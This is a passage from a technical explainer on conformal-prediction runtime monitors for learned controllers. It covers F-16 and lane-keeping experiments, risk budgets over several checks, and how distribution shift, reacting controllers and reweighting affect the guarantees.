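Lindemann and colleagues tested the method in two simulators with a permitted risk of 5 per cent. For an F-16 fighter, the monitor predicted whether the altitude would stay at or above 750 m for the next two seconds. For a car in a long left turn, they monitored two neural-network controllers, one trained by imitation and the other using a learned barrier function. The car had to stay within 2.25 m of the lane's centre. Under a second requirement, whenever the car was 1.25 m or more from the centre, it had to return to within 1.25 m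 in the next five seconds and stay there for five more.

| Test | Calibration runs | Error at most C | Not cleared, or satisfied the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| F-16, altitude | 5,680 | 96 of 100 | 100 of 100 |
| Imitation, stay in lane | 200 | 95 of 100 | 99 of 100 |
| Barrier function, stay in lane | 200 | 95 of 100 | 100 of 100 |
| Imitation, return to centre | 200 | 98 of 100 | 99 of 100 |
| Barrier function, return to centre | 200 | 92 of 100 | 98 of 100 |

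These results fit the theory. Even the 92 is consistent with a true rate of 95 per cent, which would give 92 or fewer about one time in eight. The last column is less informative, because a monitor that never cleared any run would also score 100.

Lindemann and colleagues also describe an indirect method, which bounds the error in the predicted state at each future time step and then calculates the worst robustness within those bounds. This shows which part of the formula is at risk and when. But the method must divide the permitted risk among all time steps. For the F-16's 200 steps, each gets 0.025 per cent, so even with 5,680 calibration runs the bound at each step is the largest error seen. For the car, 200 runs were too few, and they used only the direct method.

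Both methods work well with changing requirements because the network predicts trajectories rather than whether a requirement is met. When an engineer changes a threshold or deadline, the direct method recalculates the robustness of the stored calibration runs and finds a new C without retraining the network.

The guarantee covers a single check, made at a time chosen in advance. If a monitor checks a run 100 times and the total risk must stay within 5 per cent, it can allow only 0.05 per cent for each check. It then needs at least 1,999 calibration runs, because with fewer the required position lies beyond the end of the sorted list.

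### When the new runs are different

The rank argument fails if the new run comes from a different distribution than the calibration runs. A monitor calibrated on dry roads has no guarantee in snow, however many calibration runs it used. Delgrange gives a similar example for learned models. A warehouse robot discovers a shortcut that its model predicts is safe, but the model's training data did not include the forklifts that use the shortcut. Delgrange proposes that a verifier mark such a route as uncertified until the robot has collected enough data, although the paper is a research agenda and does not test this.

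A controller that reacts to the monitor can cause the same problem. Suppose engineers calibrate a monitor while its warnings have no effect on the car, then program the car to brake whenever the monitor does not clear a run. A pedestrian who would have waited for the car to pass may step into the road as it slows. The calibration data did not include this behaviour, so the predictor's errors can be larger than C.

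The engineers can collect new runs with the reacting controller and calibrate again. But if the controller then uses the new value of C, it will brake in different situations, and the new runs will no longer represent its behaviour. The engineers can avoid this by leaving the controller's threshold unchanged and using the second calibration only to report the risk. For a reinforcement-learning agent, every policy update can change the distribution of runs, so a calibration made early in training soon becomes outdated.

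If the engineers know how conditions have changed, they can reweight the calibration runs, a method that Tibshirani and colleagues described in 2019. Suppose 10 per cent of the calibration runs took place in rain, but half of the new runs will. Each rainy calibration run then counts nine times as much as a dry one when the program computes C. This works only if the distribution of errors in rain and the distribution on dry roads have not changed.

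If engineers know only that the change is small, they can leave a safety margin. If no event's probability differs by more than 2 percentage points between calibration and use, calibrating for a risk of 3 per cent keeps the actual risk below 5 per cent. With 99 runs, this means using the 97th smallest error instead of the 95th. The 2-point limit is hard to justify, because a rare new situation may not appear in any of the data. Other researchers use conformal methods to detect inputs that differ from the calibration data, and *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction* (2024) cites several examples.

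An engineer could use a conformal limit on the position error in Feng and colleagues' shield, for instance by stopping the train 1 m earlier if the limit is 1 m. The combined risk would then be at most the shield's own risk plus the risk that the error exceeds the limit. However, even a single conformal limit would need almost ten million calibration runs to match the shield's budget of 10⁻⁷ per episode. Feng and colleagues reach such small risks with far fewer measurements only because they assume the noise is Gaussian, even for errors so rare that no test is likely to produce them.
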